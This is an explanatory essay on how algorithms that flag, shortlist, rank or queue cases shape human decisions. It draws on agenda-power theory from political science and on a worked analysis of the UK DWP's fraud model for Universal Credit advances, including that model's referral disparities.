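# How algorithms shape human decisions by flagging, shortlisting and ranking the options

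## How an algorithm can shape a decision that a person makes

Employers, tax authorities, hospitals and benefits offices often have more cases than their staff can look at. Many use an algorithm to choose which cases staff will see, or to put the cases in order. An algorithm here means any computer procedure, from a short list of fixed rules to a trained statistical model. A person then decides whom to hire, which claim to stop or which patient to treat, and under the organisation's rules this formal decision settles the case. The algorithm can still have a large effect on the result, because people choose among the cases that reach them. This influence is called agenda power, and it comes from controlling which options people consider and in what order.

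*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, 2023), a research summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, gives the example of a hiring manager with 500 applications for one job and time for 10 interviews. An AI tool processes all 500 and produces a shortlist. The manager interviews the people on it and makes the final pick. If the shortlist has 10 names, no person reads the other 490 applications.

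People narrowed options this way before software did. Elkind, Han and Xia (2026), in *Shortlisting*, describe how the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, lets residents vote on projects for public money. Each cycle brings in over 1,000 proposals, and volunteers spend four months cutting them to around 20 for the ballot, so voters also never see about 98% of the ideas. Software can do this on a much larger scale. Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez (2022), in *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection*, consider screening thousands or even millions of candidates, for instance when searching electronic health records for patients who may qualify for a medical trial.

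### From the pool to the formal decision

The process starts with a pool of N cases, all of which could have come before the person who decides. Here N is 500. (An algorithm may already have had a hand in the pool itself, if the employer used one to choose whom to invite to apply.)

Next the algorithm gives each case a score. Wang and colleagues write x for a candidate's recorded features, such as qualifications and years of experience, and f for the function that turns x into a score f(x) between 0 and 1. A higher score means that the candidate is more likely to be qualified. Nobody can measure "qualified" directly, so the designers have to pick a stand-in, perhaps whether similar people stayed in the job for a year, and their choice affects every score.

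The scores then have to be turned into a selection, usually with a cut-off, which often depends on how much staff time is available. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) sets the cut-off so that the cases above it exactly fill the available capacity. If there is time to interview 10 of 500 applicants, or 2%, the cut-off is the 98th percentile of the scores. In general, it is F⁻¹(1 − k/N), where k is the number of cases a person has time for, N is the number of cases in the pool, and F⁻¹ gives the score below which a given share of the pool lies. This kind of cut-off depends on who else applies. An applicant who ranks eighth of 500 gets an interview, but if another 500 similar people apply, the same application will rank around sixteenth and miss out.

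The alternative is to let the shortlist's length vary. Wang and colleagues look for the shortest list that can be expected to hold a chosen number of qualified people. If each score were the person's true probability of being qualified, the algorithm could simply add up the scores from the highest down until they reached that number. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 add up to 5, so a manager who wants five qualified people to choose from would need to see seven. Real scores are at best right on average, so that about 70% of the people who score 0.7 turn out to be qualified. Wang and colleagues prove that this is not enough to guarantee a good shortlist for every pool. Their guarantee holds across many pools, which makes it more useful to a large employer than to a manager with one vacancy.

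The k cases that come through form the option set, the part of the pool that the decider sees. In the full paper behind the Montreal summary, Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) model an algorithm that passes k of n items to a person, who picks one and cannot choose any item outside those k. The algorithm in effect chooses alone when k is 1, and the person does when k equals n. The hiring manager, who sees 10 of 500, is between these extremes.

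Finally, the manager makes the formal decision by interviewing the ten applicants and hiring one. The 490 applicants who weren't shortlisted receive a rejection, though no person has considered any of them.

### Four forms of selection

The manager can receive the same 500 scores in four forms, which differ most in what happens by default to the cases the algorithm did not pick.

| Form | What the algorithm does | In the hiring example | What happens to the rest |
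| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag | Marks some cases for a person to examine | Marks 10 applications for a check on forged qualifications | 490 pass without a check |
| Shortlist | Passes on a few cases, from which a person must choose | Sends the manager 10 names | 490 drop out |
| Ranking | Puts the options in order and formally removes none | Shows all 500, highest score first | They stay available to a manager who reads that far |
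| Triage queue | Sets the order in which staff handle waiting cases | Has the manager interview 10 people a week, highest score first | They wait, the last of them until week 50 |

An algorithm's omission can help or hurt an applicant. The algorithm can let an applicant with a forged diploma through by not flagging them, or eliminate a good applicant by leaving them off the shortlist.

A ranking doesn't remove any options, but its effect depends on how far down the list the reader goes. *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (2025) models a firm that considers only the top-ranked options, and in that model the firm considers fewer of them as the ranking becomes more accurate. Order also affects how people judge the options they read. Donahue describes anchoring, the well-documented tendency to regard items near the top of a list as better, whatever their real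 quality. The manager may therefore make a different hire when ten names are listed by score than when the same ten are listed alphabetically.

The queue can exclude people as a shortlist does, although it looks like the mildest method because everyone is meant to get a turn eventually. If the manager fills the job in week three, after interviewing 30 of the 500 applicants, the other 470 never get an interview, and the queue has worked as a shortlist of 30. Where people are waiting for treatment or for money to live on, the delay itself can do harm.

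In medicine, "triage" means sorting patients by how urgently they need care, but organisations now use the word loosely. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, a legal study of systems used in migration and asylum, points out that the UK Home Office has used it for a tool that picks out couples to investigate for possible sham marriages. In the table's terms, this is a flag. Palmiotto calls such tools "automated suspicion" to distinguish them from software that only assigns files to caseworkers.

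### Counting the errors

Suppose that 50 of the 500 applicants would do the job well, and that the algorithm's shortlist of ten includes seven of them. The other three on the shortlist are false positives (wrongly picked out), and the 43 good applicants left off it are false negatives (wrongly passed over). Statisticians call the share of selections that are correct the precision, which here is 70%. That figure is realistic, since Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, got 70–80% when they predicted which 150 people (a plausible workload for the staff) were most likely to return to the Los Angeles misdemeanour system.

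| Who picks the ten | Suitable people picked | False positives | False negatives | Selections that prove correct | Suitable people missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The algorithm | 7 | 3 | 43 | 70% | 86% |
| A perfect algorithm | 10 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 80% |
| Chance, on average | 1 | 9 | 49 | 10% | 98% |

Even a perfect algorithm would miss 40 of the 50 suitable people, because there are only ten interviews. If the pool contains P suitable people and there are k places, with k < P, the share missed is at least 1 − k/P. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) makes the same point about aid programmes with few places, where even a highly predictive model can miss nearly everyone in need. A high rate of missed cases is therefore weak evidence against an algorithm. Comparing the algorithm with a baseline, meaning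 another way of picking the same number of cases, is more useful. This algorithm finds seven suitable people, while picking at random would find one on average.

Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The algorithm sorts 454 of the 500 applicants correctly (it rightly picked 7 and rightly left out 447), which is about 91%, but a program that picked nobody would be 90% accurate.

Interviewing more people may also help more than improving the software. At the same 70% precision, twenty interviews would reach 14 suitable people, four more than a perfect algorithm would find with ten. Precision would probably be lower further down the list, but the advantage would disappear only if it fell to 50% across all twenty. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) analyzes this trade-off between capacity and prediction, in theory and in a real case, and concludes that prediction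 is not always the most important part.

The manager will discover the three false positives within days, in the interviews. The 43 false negatives leave no trace on the manager's desk.

Papers differ in what they call "positive". *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies software that predicts which college students will complete their programmes. It uses "positive" to mean predicted to succeed, so a struggling student who is left off an adviser's list is a false positive. The same student is a false negative under the definition in the table above, where "positive" means picked out for attention.

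### Selection as a burden and as a chance

Which kind of error does harm depends on whether selection gives a person an opportunity, such as an interview, or imposes a burden, such as a fraud investigation. *Aequitas* (2018), a toolkit for auditing predictive systems, therefore advises auditors to look at the people wrongly selected when selection is "punitive" and at the people missed when it is "assistive". The reasoning for the assistive case is that extra help does no harm to someone who did not need it.

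McConvey and colleagues give some reason to doubt that last step. In a composite scene based on fieldwork at an Ontario college, they describe an adviser with a list of 40 flagged students. One student is on the list largely because of her postal code, her funding source and being the first in her family to go to college. She is managing well, and the offer of help burdens her because she takes the flag as a judgement that she does not belong. Another student is struggling with coursework in his third language, but the model scores him as likely to succeed, so he appears on no list. The adviser first learns that he exists when he fails to register for the next term, after he has missed the chance to get help.

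When an algorithm selects people for investigation, they bear a burden before anyone makes a formal decision. A claimant whom investigators clear after three months has still been under investigation for three months. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that a human check before the final penalty is an insufficient safeguard, because by then the people selected have already been treated differently from everyone else. Amnesty is campaigning for a ban on risk profiling in policing, migration and social security, but one can accept the point about timing without accepting the ban.

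### How selection differs from full automation and from advice

In full automation, no person takes part in the decision. *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* (2025) gives the example of a spam filter, which keeps unwanted messages out of an inbox without anyone looking at them. It also describes a bank employee who uses an AI system's credit assessment to help decide whether to grant a loan. In that case the system gives advice, because the employee sees the loan application whatever the score.

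*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, compared the investigation decisions that staff made with and without an algorithm, and estimated what the algorithm would have decided alone. Disparities between demographic groups were smallest when staff and algorithm worked together, although some of the estimates are imprecise. Staff could depart from the algorithm in any case they were judging. Similarly, a bank employee who distrusts a credit score can set it aside and read the application. But a hiring manager who distrusts a shortlist can reject all ten names and still will not have seen the other 490 applicants.

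Some algorithms show a person every case but only part of the information in each. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), for example, the algorithm has access to each full job application and shows the hiring manager only some of the facts in it.

Common terms tend to blur the distinction between selection and advice. Amnesty International's glossary uses "semi-automated" both for systems that select cases for review and for systems that suggest outcomes. Engineers often use a ten-level scale of automation, which *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) adapts from earlier work by Parasuraman and colleagues. At level one the computer gives no help, at level two it offers every alternative, at level three it narrows them to a few, at level four it suggests one, and at level ten it acts without human involvement. The hiring tool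 belongs at level three, as does much other software. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) found that 20 of 36 data-analysis systems offered users a few options instead of the full set. But the scale reflects who makes the final choice, not how much of the pool has been removed by then, so a tool that cut 12 applications to 10 would also be at level three.

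For the 490 applicants left off the shortlist, the hiring tool works much as the spam filter does, while a person decides about the other ten. The employer can truthfully say that the algorithm makes no decisions, since it has hired nobody and the manager may take any of the ten or none. Palmiotto recounts that the Home Office similarly defended a tool that sorted visa applicants by risk, saying it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". But a rejected applicant can also truthfully say that the algorithm settled the outcome for 490 of the 500 people. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) trace the difficulty to processes with several stages, where it is ambiguous which stage contains the decision and an early automated step can rule out later outcomes despite the human input that follows. The manager had time for only ten applicants, so 490 would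 have been excluded under any method, but the algorithm determined which 490. This leaves open how much of the result should be attributed to the algorithm.

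## Power over the agenda

Political scientists faced a similar problem of attribution around 1960, when they tried to establish who ran American cities. Robert Dahl studied New Haven, Connecticut, and judged people's influence by how often they got an important policy adopted or vetoed someone else's. Merelman (1968) recounts in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power* that researchers who worked this way, who called themselves pluralists, concluded that shifting coalitions controlled local politics and rarely found a single elite that won on every issue.

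Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, replied that this method misses half of the subject. People also exercise power when they sustain values and rules of procedure that keep some issues from coming up. New Haven's Citizens Action Commission had never vetoed a proposal by the mayor, Richard Lee, and Dahl took this as a sign that the commission was weak. Bachrach and Baratz thought it might equally have been strong, because Lee may have proposed only what it would accept.

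In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) used the term "nondecision" for cases where prevailing values, accepted rules or existing power relations stop a grievance from becoming an issue that anyone has to decide. One of their examples came from a study of a small town called Springdale, where school administrators had serious complaints but kept quiet because the town settled everything by unanimous vote and its leaders held firmly rural values. If the leaders had debated and rejected the complaints, that would have been an ordinary decision. An applicant whom an algorithm leaves off a shortlist is in much the same position as the administrators, since no person ever rejects the application on its merits.

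### The proposer and the fallback

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, model control of the agenda mathematically. An agency proposes a budget, and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, the outcome is a fallback the agency cannot change, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The agency wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters prefer.

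Suppose a single voter wants spending of 100, dislikes overspending and underspending equally, and faces a fallback of 40. The fallback is 60 below what the voter wants, so the voter will accept any budget up to 60 above it, and the agency proposes 160. The voter is indifferent at exactly 160, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that indifferent voters say yes. In general, a voter who wants m and faces a lower fallback r will accept anything up to 2m − r.

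| Fallback | Highest budget the voter accepts | Excess over what the voter wants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 40 | 160 | 60 |
| 70 | 130 | 30 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

The voter makes the formal decision freely and with full information, but the agency takes the whole gain, leaving the voter no better off than under the fallback. An agency whose own ideal was 130 would propose 130, leaving the voter some of the gain. The figure of 160 depends on the assumption that the voter dislikes overspending and underspending equally, but Romer and Rosenthal's main result doesn't. As long as each voter has one ideal level of spending and likes budgets less the further they are from it in either direction, lowering a fallback that is already below the median voter's ideal never reduces the budget the agency can get approved, and generally raises it.

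Romer and Rosenthal illustrate their model with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the department can get voters to approve, although a standard cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge whatever the old one's condition. They also proposed testing the model on school districts in Oregon. Without a vote, a district could raise only a fallback sum based on what it had spent in 1916 plus 6% a year, and in many districts this sum was zero. If the model is right, those districts should have larger school budgets than otherwise similar districts with a generous fallback. If rival proposers compete for votes, the fallback should make no difference. They were still developing this test when they published the model.

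### Choosing the order of votes

Control of the agenda can go further when a group decides by majority. Suppose three council members have money for one project.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Clinic | Library | Road |
| 2 | Library | Road | Clinic |
| 3 | Road | Clinic | Library |

The clinic beats the library by two votes to one, the library beats the road, and the road beats the clinic. This is a voting cycle, in which every option loses to another. If the chair puts two projects to a vote and then sets the winner against the remaining one, the project that enters last wins. A chair who wants the library can get it by starting with a vote between the road and the clinic.

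The chair can even get the council to choose an option that every member ranks below another. Suppose the options also include a smaller library at the same price, which all three members rank just below the full library. The chair first puts the full library against the clinic, and the clinic wins. The road then beats the clinic, and the smaller library beats the road with the votes of members 1 and 2. The council has chosen the smaller library, though every member preferred the full one.

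*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) proved that cycles like this are normal when options differ in two or more dimensions, such as spending on schools and spending on roads. Unless some option is unbeaten, which is very unlikely, a series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to a much wider range of preferences. McKelvey found that the votes can end at an option that everyone likes less than some alternative, as in the council example.

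Real chairs have less freedom than the theorem implies. In *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) point out that it assumes the chair knows everyone's preferences, members vote sincerely even when they barely care, and the chair can put any number of proposals in any order. They show that moving the outcome away from the centre of opinion can take an impractically long series of votes, or one that swings wildly between extremes. Parliamentary procedure in Britain and America also normally puts the status quo to the vote last. The chair can then do no better than to offer only their favourite among the options that beat the status quo, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model. For example, if the median voter wants a budget of 100, a status quo of 40 loses to every budget between 40 and 160, because all of these are closer to 100.

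Members who see the whole agenda in advance can defend themselves by voting strategically. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987), the chair has more influence over these strategic voters than earlier theory suggested. That theory held that strategic voting greatly reduces the chair's power, but it considered only one of the types of agenda that legislatures use.

### One official and an algorithm's list

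McKelvey's theorem does not apply to a hiring manager who works alone. A manager with consistent preferences who prefers Ahmed to Berta and Berta to Chen also prefers Ahmed to Chen, and will choose Ahmed whatever order the names appear in. Order can still affect a manager who tires, stops early or anchors on the first name, but the theorem does not cover these effects of attention and judgement. The theorem could become relevant if a panel of three interviewers compared the finalists in successive votes, in the order of the software's ranking.

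Romer and Rosenthal's model applies here in part. Their agency works out how much the voter will tolerate and asks for exactly that. An ordinary scoring model has no information about what the manager would tolerate and produces the same ten names whether an unfilled vacancy would be a nuisance or a disaster, so there is no reason to expect it to push the manager to that limit. A system trained to get its suggestions accepted might come closer. Elkind and colleagues include AI systems among the shortlisters whose incentives researchers should model, and say that an AI's incentive lies in its loss function, the measure of error that training reduces.

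The fallback, which is what happens if the decision-maker rejects every option, affects the choice even if the algorithm takes no account of it. Given the same ten names, a manager who must fill a post by the end of the month or lose it will accept a weaker candidate than a manager who can advertise again.

The model also helps explain why the length of a list is a poor guide to how much choice it gives. Suppose the agency has to offer the voter ten budgets instead of one. It can offer 160, 165, 170 and so on up to 205, and the voter will still end up with 160. Ten budgets drawn at random between 0 and 200 would be much more useful, because the closest would on average be only about 9 away from 100. Similarly, a shortlist of ten applicants gives a manager little choice if all ten score highly for the same reason and the manager cares about something else.

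This can happen without anyone intending it. Elkind and colleagues give an example in which a city will fund two of five projects, A to E, that cost the same. Four residents each have a different favourite among A, B, C and D, and all four put E second. A shortlist of A, B, C and D contains everyone's favourite and satisfies a well-known standard of fairness for choosing a committee. But it leaves out E, which any final pair must include to meet the same standard. Elkind and colleagues therefore propose judging a shortlist by whether the decision people make from it meets the standards one would apply if their preferences over all the options were known.

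They add that a shortlist can be objectionable even when it does not change the result. If it leaves out a popular option that would have come second anyway, that option's supporters may feel manipulated and stay away next time.

Bachrach and Baratz point out that a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass does not have power over Congress just because it passes them all. Similarly, a manager may accept everything a tool suggests because its designers trained it on that manager's past choices. An algorithm with a low override rate, meaning that the person rejects few of its selections, may therefore have a large influence or almost none.

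### Closed and open lists

A list is closed if the person must choose from it or take the fallback, and open if the person can also bring in options from the rest of the pool. Legislatures have a similar distinction. According to study notes on Romer and Rosenthal's model, a committee can keep a matter from the floor, in which case the status quo stands. If it sends a proposal, the result depends on whether other members may put forward alternatives. When the voter wants 100, spending stays at 40 if the committee sends nothing, can reach 160 if it makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and ends at 100 if anyone may propose an amendment.

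Many lists are formally open, but going beyond them takes effort. Suppose the voter dislikes drafting an amendment as much as a budget that is 20 away from the ideal of 100. The voter will then accept any budget up to 120 and amend anything higher, so the agency will propose 120. If amending took less effort, the proposal would be closer to 100. If the voter disliked drafting an amendment more than a budget 60 away from the ideal, the right to amend would be worthless, because the voter would rather fall back on 40 than use it.

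A hiring manager who may look at all 500 applications has this kind of right. At five minutes each, the 490 that the algorithm left out would take about 41 hours to read. Unlike the voter, who knows that a budget of 100 is possible, the manager can't find out whether there is a better applicant among the 490 without doing the reading that the shortlist was meant to save. On most days, the shortlist will therefore work as a closed list, whatever the employer's rules permit. A search function, or a few extra applications drawn at random, would probably do more to open it than a formal right to see everything.

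### Whether anyone can observe what never reaches a decision

The pluralists had an answer to Bachrach and Baratz, and it applies to algorithms too. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Researchers can test a claim about power only against things they can observe.
2. When a matter never reaches a decision, nothing happens that they could observe.
3. So nobody can test claims about this kind of power, let alone measure it.

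Merelman invokes falsifiability, the philosopher Karl Popper's requirement that evidence could in principle prove a theory wrong. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, argues on more practical grounds that research on nondecisions rests on unrealistic assumptions about politics and needs data that are hard or impossible to get. Even the data one can collect, he argues, would not support sensible conclusions about who has power. He also complains that the concept kept broadening, until by 1970 Bachrach and Baratz's definition seemed to imply that a decision-maker commits a nondecision every time he wins.

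Bachrach and Baratz anticipated part of this. They accepted that a nondecision is invisible, but argued that researchers can observe the grievance and the values and rules that suppress it, as they did in Springdale. That reply is only partly convincing, because someone still has to show that the rules caused the silence. Wolfinger notes that Bachrach and Baratz later conceded that asking the people involved would help little, because they may be unaware of what happened or want to hide it.

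But Wolfinger's treatment of New Haven suggests that the second premise is too strong. He cites evidence against the idea that the commission secretly constrained the mayor, including its local reputation in the early 1960s for being under the mayor's control. If evidence can count against a claim of hidden influence, the claim is testable, at least in that case.

The premise is weaker still for an algorithm that works on a recorded pool. Nobody in New Haven had a list of all the proposals Lee might have made, but an employer can keep a list of all 500 applicants with their scores and the cut-off. The employer can then rerun the selection with a different model or cut-off to see who would have been selected. Elkind and colleagues suggest that a well-documented shortlisting method based on machine learning may be more transparent than the informal methods cities use now. The scores don't show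 how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, and someone would have to examine cases the algorithm passed over to find that out. The objection still applies fully to people who never entered the pool, such as those who saw no advertisement.

Wolfinger's complaint about the growing definition of power also applies to algorithmic influence. If every omission counts as an exercise of power, the hiring tool has exercised power 490 times, and a lottery would have done the same. Counting only the difference from a baseline, such as that lottery, avoids this problem.

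### Whose influence it is

The other objection accepts that the list affects the result but denies that the algorithm has any power:

1. Only someone with aims can have power over others.
2. An algorithm has no aims, and people choose what it predicts and where the cut-off lies.
3. So any power in the arrangement belongs to those people.

Bachrach and Baratz's definitions support the first step. In their 1963 paper, A has power over B only if their values conflict and B complies for fear of a penalty that A could impose. If A changes B's course of action without any threat, they call it influence. If B does not recognise that someone is making a demand, they call it manipulation. A shortlist carries no threat, so under these definitions it is not an exercise of power. "Agenda power" is a looser term that requires only that control over the options affects the outcome.

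Bachrach and Baratz say that a group can dominate a city without being conscious of it, because nobody has ever seriously challenged its position. This suggests that power doesn't need to be deliberate, but it does little to show that an algorithm can have power, since such a group still has interests that its position serves.

Changing the cut-off is a better test. Suppose the employer's recruitment manager, who runs the software but doesn't do the hiring, cuts the shortlist from ten names to five and leaves the model alone. Every applicant keeps the same score, but the applicant in eighth place, whom the hiring manager would have chosen, is no longer on the list. The recruitment manager has changed who gets the job without altering the algorithm, as one would expect if the objection is right. An audit of the model alone could not reveal how much the list restricts the hiring manager, because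 the model is the same before and after the change.

Yet the recruitment manager chose only how many names to drop. The scores determined which ones.

| How the recruitment manager handles the ten names | Chance that the applicant in eighth place reaches the hiring manager |
| --- | --- |
| Passes on all ten | 100% |
| Keeps five drawn by lot | 50% |
| Keeps the five with the highest scores | 0% |

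There is no uniquely correct way to divide the loss between the cut and the scores, because the two work together. One could attribute half to each, but one could equally attribute all of it to the cut, since the scores make no difference to who is on the list while all ten names go through. With five places, selection by score instead of by lot lowers this applicant's chance of being seen from 50% to zero and raises the third-place applicant's from 50% to 100%, whether or not the algorithm wants anything.

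The objection is therefore right about power in the strict sense, and about who should answer for it. The recruitment manager has to justify the cut-off of five, and whoever chose what the model should predict has to justify that choice. But the model still makes a difference of its own, since a different model with the same cut-off could have put the eighth applicant fourth. The people who chose the target may not have foreseen this either, because in a trained model they pick what to predict, and the training process works out from past data how much each feature should count. Romer and Rosenthal's agency knows its voters and intends the result it gets, whereas the manager and whoever chose the target made general choices and need not have known of the eighth applicant.

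## Flagging: choosing which cases are investigated

A flag gives the decision-maker fewer options than a shortlist does. A hiring manager with a shortlist of ten names compares them and picks one, while an official who receives a flagged benefit claim looks at that claim alone and either allows or refuses it.

When an algorithm flags a benefit claim, an official examines it. Unflagged claims usually go through without examination. Nobody has decided that they didn't need one, so there is usually no decision on file for anyone to question later. The official can correct a false positive by clearing the claimant, but never sees the false negatives, which are the claims that should have been flagged and weren't.

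Flagging can change how many claims an official refuses, even if the official never makes a mistake. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent and the official has time to examine 200. If the 200 are picked at random, about two will be fraudulent, and the official will refuse those. If an algorithm picks 200 claims of which 10% are fraudulent, the official will refuse 20. The official makes every formal decision and applies the same standard in both cases, but refuses about ten times as many claims when the algorithm picks them.

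### The UK model for Universal Credit advances

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age on low incomes. New claimants who need money before their first payment can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) granted 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each on average.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, describes a machine-learning model that checks for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances. For each request, the model uses data from the claim to estimate the probability of fraud. If it rates the request as high risk, an employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the request before any money is paid. A technical record with the same title adds that DWP trained the model on the outcomes of past requests.

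DWP says that a person always intervenes and decides, and calls this the "ultimate safeguard". This is true of the requests that the model refers, but DWP's figures on delays compare these with requests that are "approved automatically", normally on the day the claimant asks. Most people would welcome an automatic approval, so the lack of human involvement does them no harm, but the safeguard covers only the requests that are referred.

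The employee doesn't see the risk score or know that a model chose the case. DWP also includes some randomly picked requests that the model rated as low risk, so that employees can't assume that everything they receive is suspicious. Employees cannot defer to a score they haven't seen, so almost all of the model's effect on refusals must come from its choice of cases. They may still be somewhat suspicious, because they know that a request has come up for review. How suspicious they are probably depends on how many low-risk requests are included, and DWP withholds figures on the scale of the model's use.

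A wrongly flagged claimant usually loses little. When the model flagged a request and an employee approved it, the median delay was one day, although the median does not show how long the longest waits were. A claimant whose request is declined can make another, and the refusal does not decide the underlying claim for Universal Credit.

### How much the model changes

The department's most senior civil servant told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in a letter that, over three years, employees had rejected around 7,000 requests that the model flagged, saving less than £5.0 million (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). That is about 2,300 rejections a year, or one for every 600 advances that DWP granted in 2024–25.

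Judging the model requires knowing how many fraudulent requests employees would have found without it. DWP compares the model with a control sample and reports that the model is 2.9 times more effective. The comparison counts a request as fraudulent if an employee refused it after a review. The control sample combines randomly chosen low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions".

If this means that half of the sample was high risk, a simple comparison could not have produced 2.9. Suppose that employees refuse a share h of high-risk requests and a share l of low-risk requests. They will refuse (h + l)/2 of a half-and-half sample, so the model's advantage over the sample is

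h ÷ [(h + l)/2] = 2h/(h + l).

This is highest when employees refuse no low-risk requests at all, and even then it is only 2.

There are two likely explanations. DWP's analysts may have weighted the results so that each group counted in proportion to its real size. Or "equal proportions" may mean that they took the same percentage of each group, for example 1% of low-risk requests and 1% of high-risk ones, which would give the sample the same make-up as the whole pool. The fairness assessment mentions no weights, so the second reading is perhaps more natural. In both cases the baseline is random choice, which is sensible. The assessment gives no refusal rates, so readers cannot check the calculation. DWP's later *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July, concerns an assessment of the model's effectiveness.

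If the baseline is random choice, the 2.9 also indicates how much fraud the model misses. If fraud is 2.9 times as common among the flagged requests as in the whole pool, and those requests make up a share s of the pool, they contain 2.9 × s of all the fraud, and the model misses the rest. DWP does not publish s, so the table shows results for several values. "Fraud" again means requests an employee would refuse.

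| Share of requests the model marks as high risk | Share of all fraud among them | Fraud rate among low-risk requests, relative to high-risk ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3% | 34% |
| 5% | 15% | 31% |
| 10% | 29% | 27% |
| 20% | 58% | 18% |

If the model marks 1% of requests, for example, 97% of the fraud is among the requests it does not mark. Other fraud controls may catch some of it. As with the shortlist of ten, most of the misses would occur because the number of reviews is limited.

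DWP's figures also allow a rough estimate of how often the model is right. DWP puts fraud and error in advances at between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25, at most 7.5% of the money it paid out. If a similar share of requests is fraudulent, and employees refuse roughly the requests that DWP's estimate would count, they refuse at most 2.9 × 7.5%, or about 22%, of flagged requests. They would then override at least 78% of flags by approving the advance. The refusal rate could be higher if other controls stop a lot of fraud before payment. But the estimate shows that employees could override most of a model's flags even when the model nearly triples the number of people they refuse.

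If the 2024–25 figure of 2.9 held in all three years, reviewing the same number of randomly chosen requests would have led to about 2,400 refusals instead of 7,000. By this measure, the model accounts for about 4,600 refusals.

Before DWP had the model and other data-driven controls, it required all claimants, not a random selection, to attend a face-to-face appointment, where staff checked their circumstances before paying an advance. The largest change from that process is for the people whom no control flags, who now get their money without an examination.

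DWP also credits the model with contributing to a fall of more than half in advances fraud. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported in 2020 around 100,000 fraudulent claims in 18 months, worth £100–150 million. That is roughly £70–100 million a year, above the £0–60 million range for 2024–25. Fraud has therefore probably fallen, although Schofield notes that DWP infers the recent figures from wider statistics because it does not measure advances fraud with random checks. The model's direct savings, at under £1.7 million a year, can explain only a small part of the fall. Schofield attributes a much larger indirect effect to the department's controls as a whole, which could include deterrence, but the letter does not give the model's share.

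A critic quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* points out that the department's case that the tool is necessary and proportionate rests partly on the size of the fraud and partly on the tool's effectiveness.

### Whom the model refers

The fairness assessment reports two ratios for each group of claimants. One compares how often the model refers their requests, and the other compares how often employees refuse the referred requests. Multiplying the two gives the relative chance that the model refers a request from that group and an employee then refuses it.

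| Group | Compared with | Referral | Refusal once referred | Refusal through the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| People who report an illness | People who do not | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

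Employees treated referred requests from UK and non-UK nationals almost identically. But non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to have an advance refused through this process, and the whole difference arose before employees saw the requests. An audit of the employees' decisions alone would therefore find no disparity by nationality.

The model may have correctly found more fraud among requests from people who presented themselves as non-UK nationals. DWP stresses that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so a high fraud rate in a category does not mean that genuine members of it are dishonest. The equal refusal rates support this reading, because if the model had held foreigners to a harsher standard, a larger share of their referred requests would probably have turned out to be sound. But this holds only if the employees judged the requests correctly. If they were also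 too suspicious of foreign claimants, the model's referrals would look more accurate than they were.

DWP's own test is harder to defend. It treats a result as good when both ratios are on the same side of 1, so couples pass because both of theirs are below 1. Yet a referred request from a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be refused as one from a single claimant, which suggests that the model referred too many couples. The result for non-UK nationals raises concern under the same test because the model referred them more often than UK nationals, while employees refused both groups at an equal rate. DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination but said it would retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

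Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that DWP could assess, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions for it to examine others, such as race or disability. The most extreme ratio in the data was a referral rate 49 times as high for people aged 66 and over, but this group made up just 0.1% of the cases.

### What the department told Parliament

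In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department answered on 22 October that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no figures.

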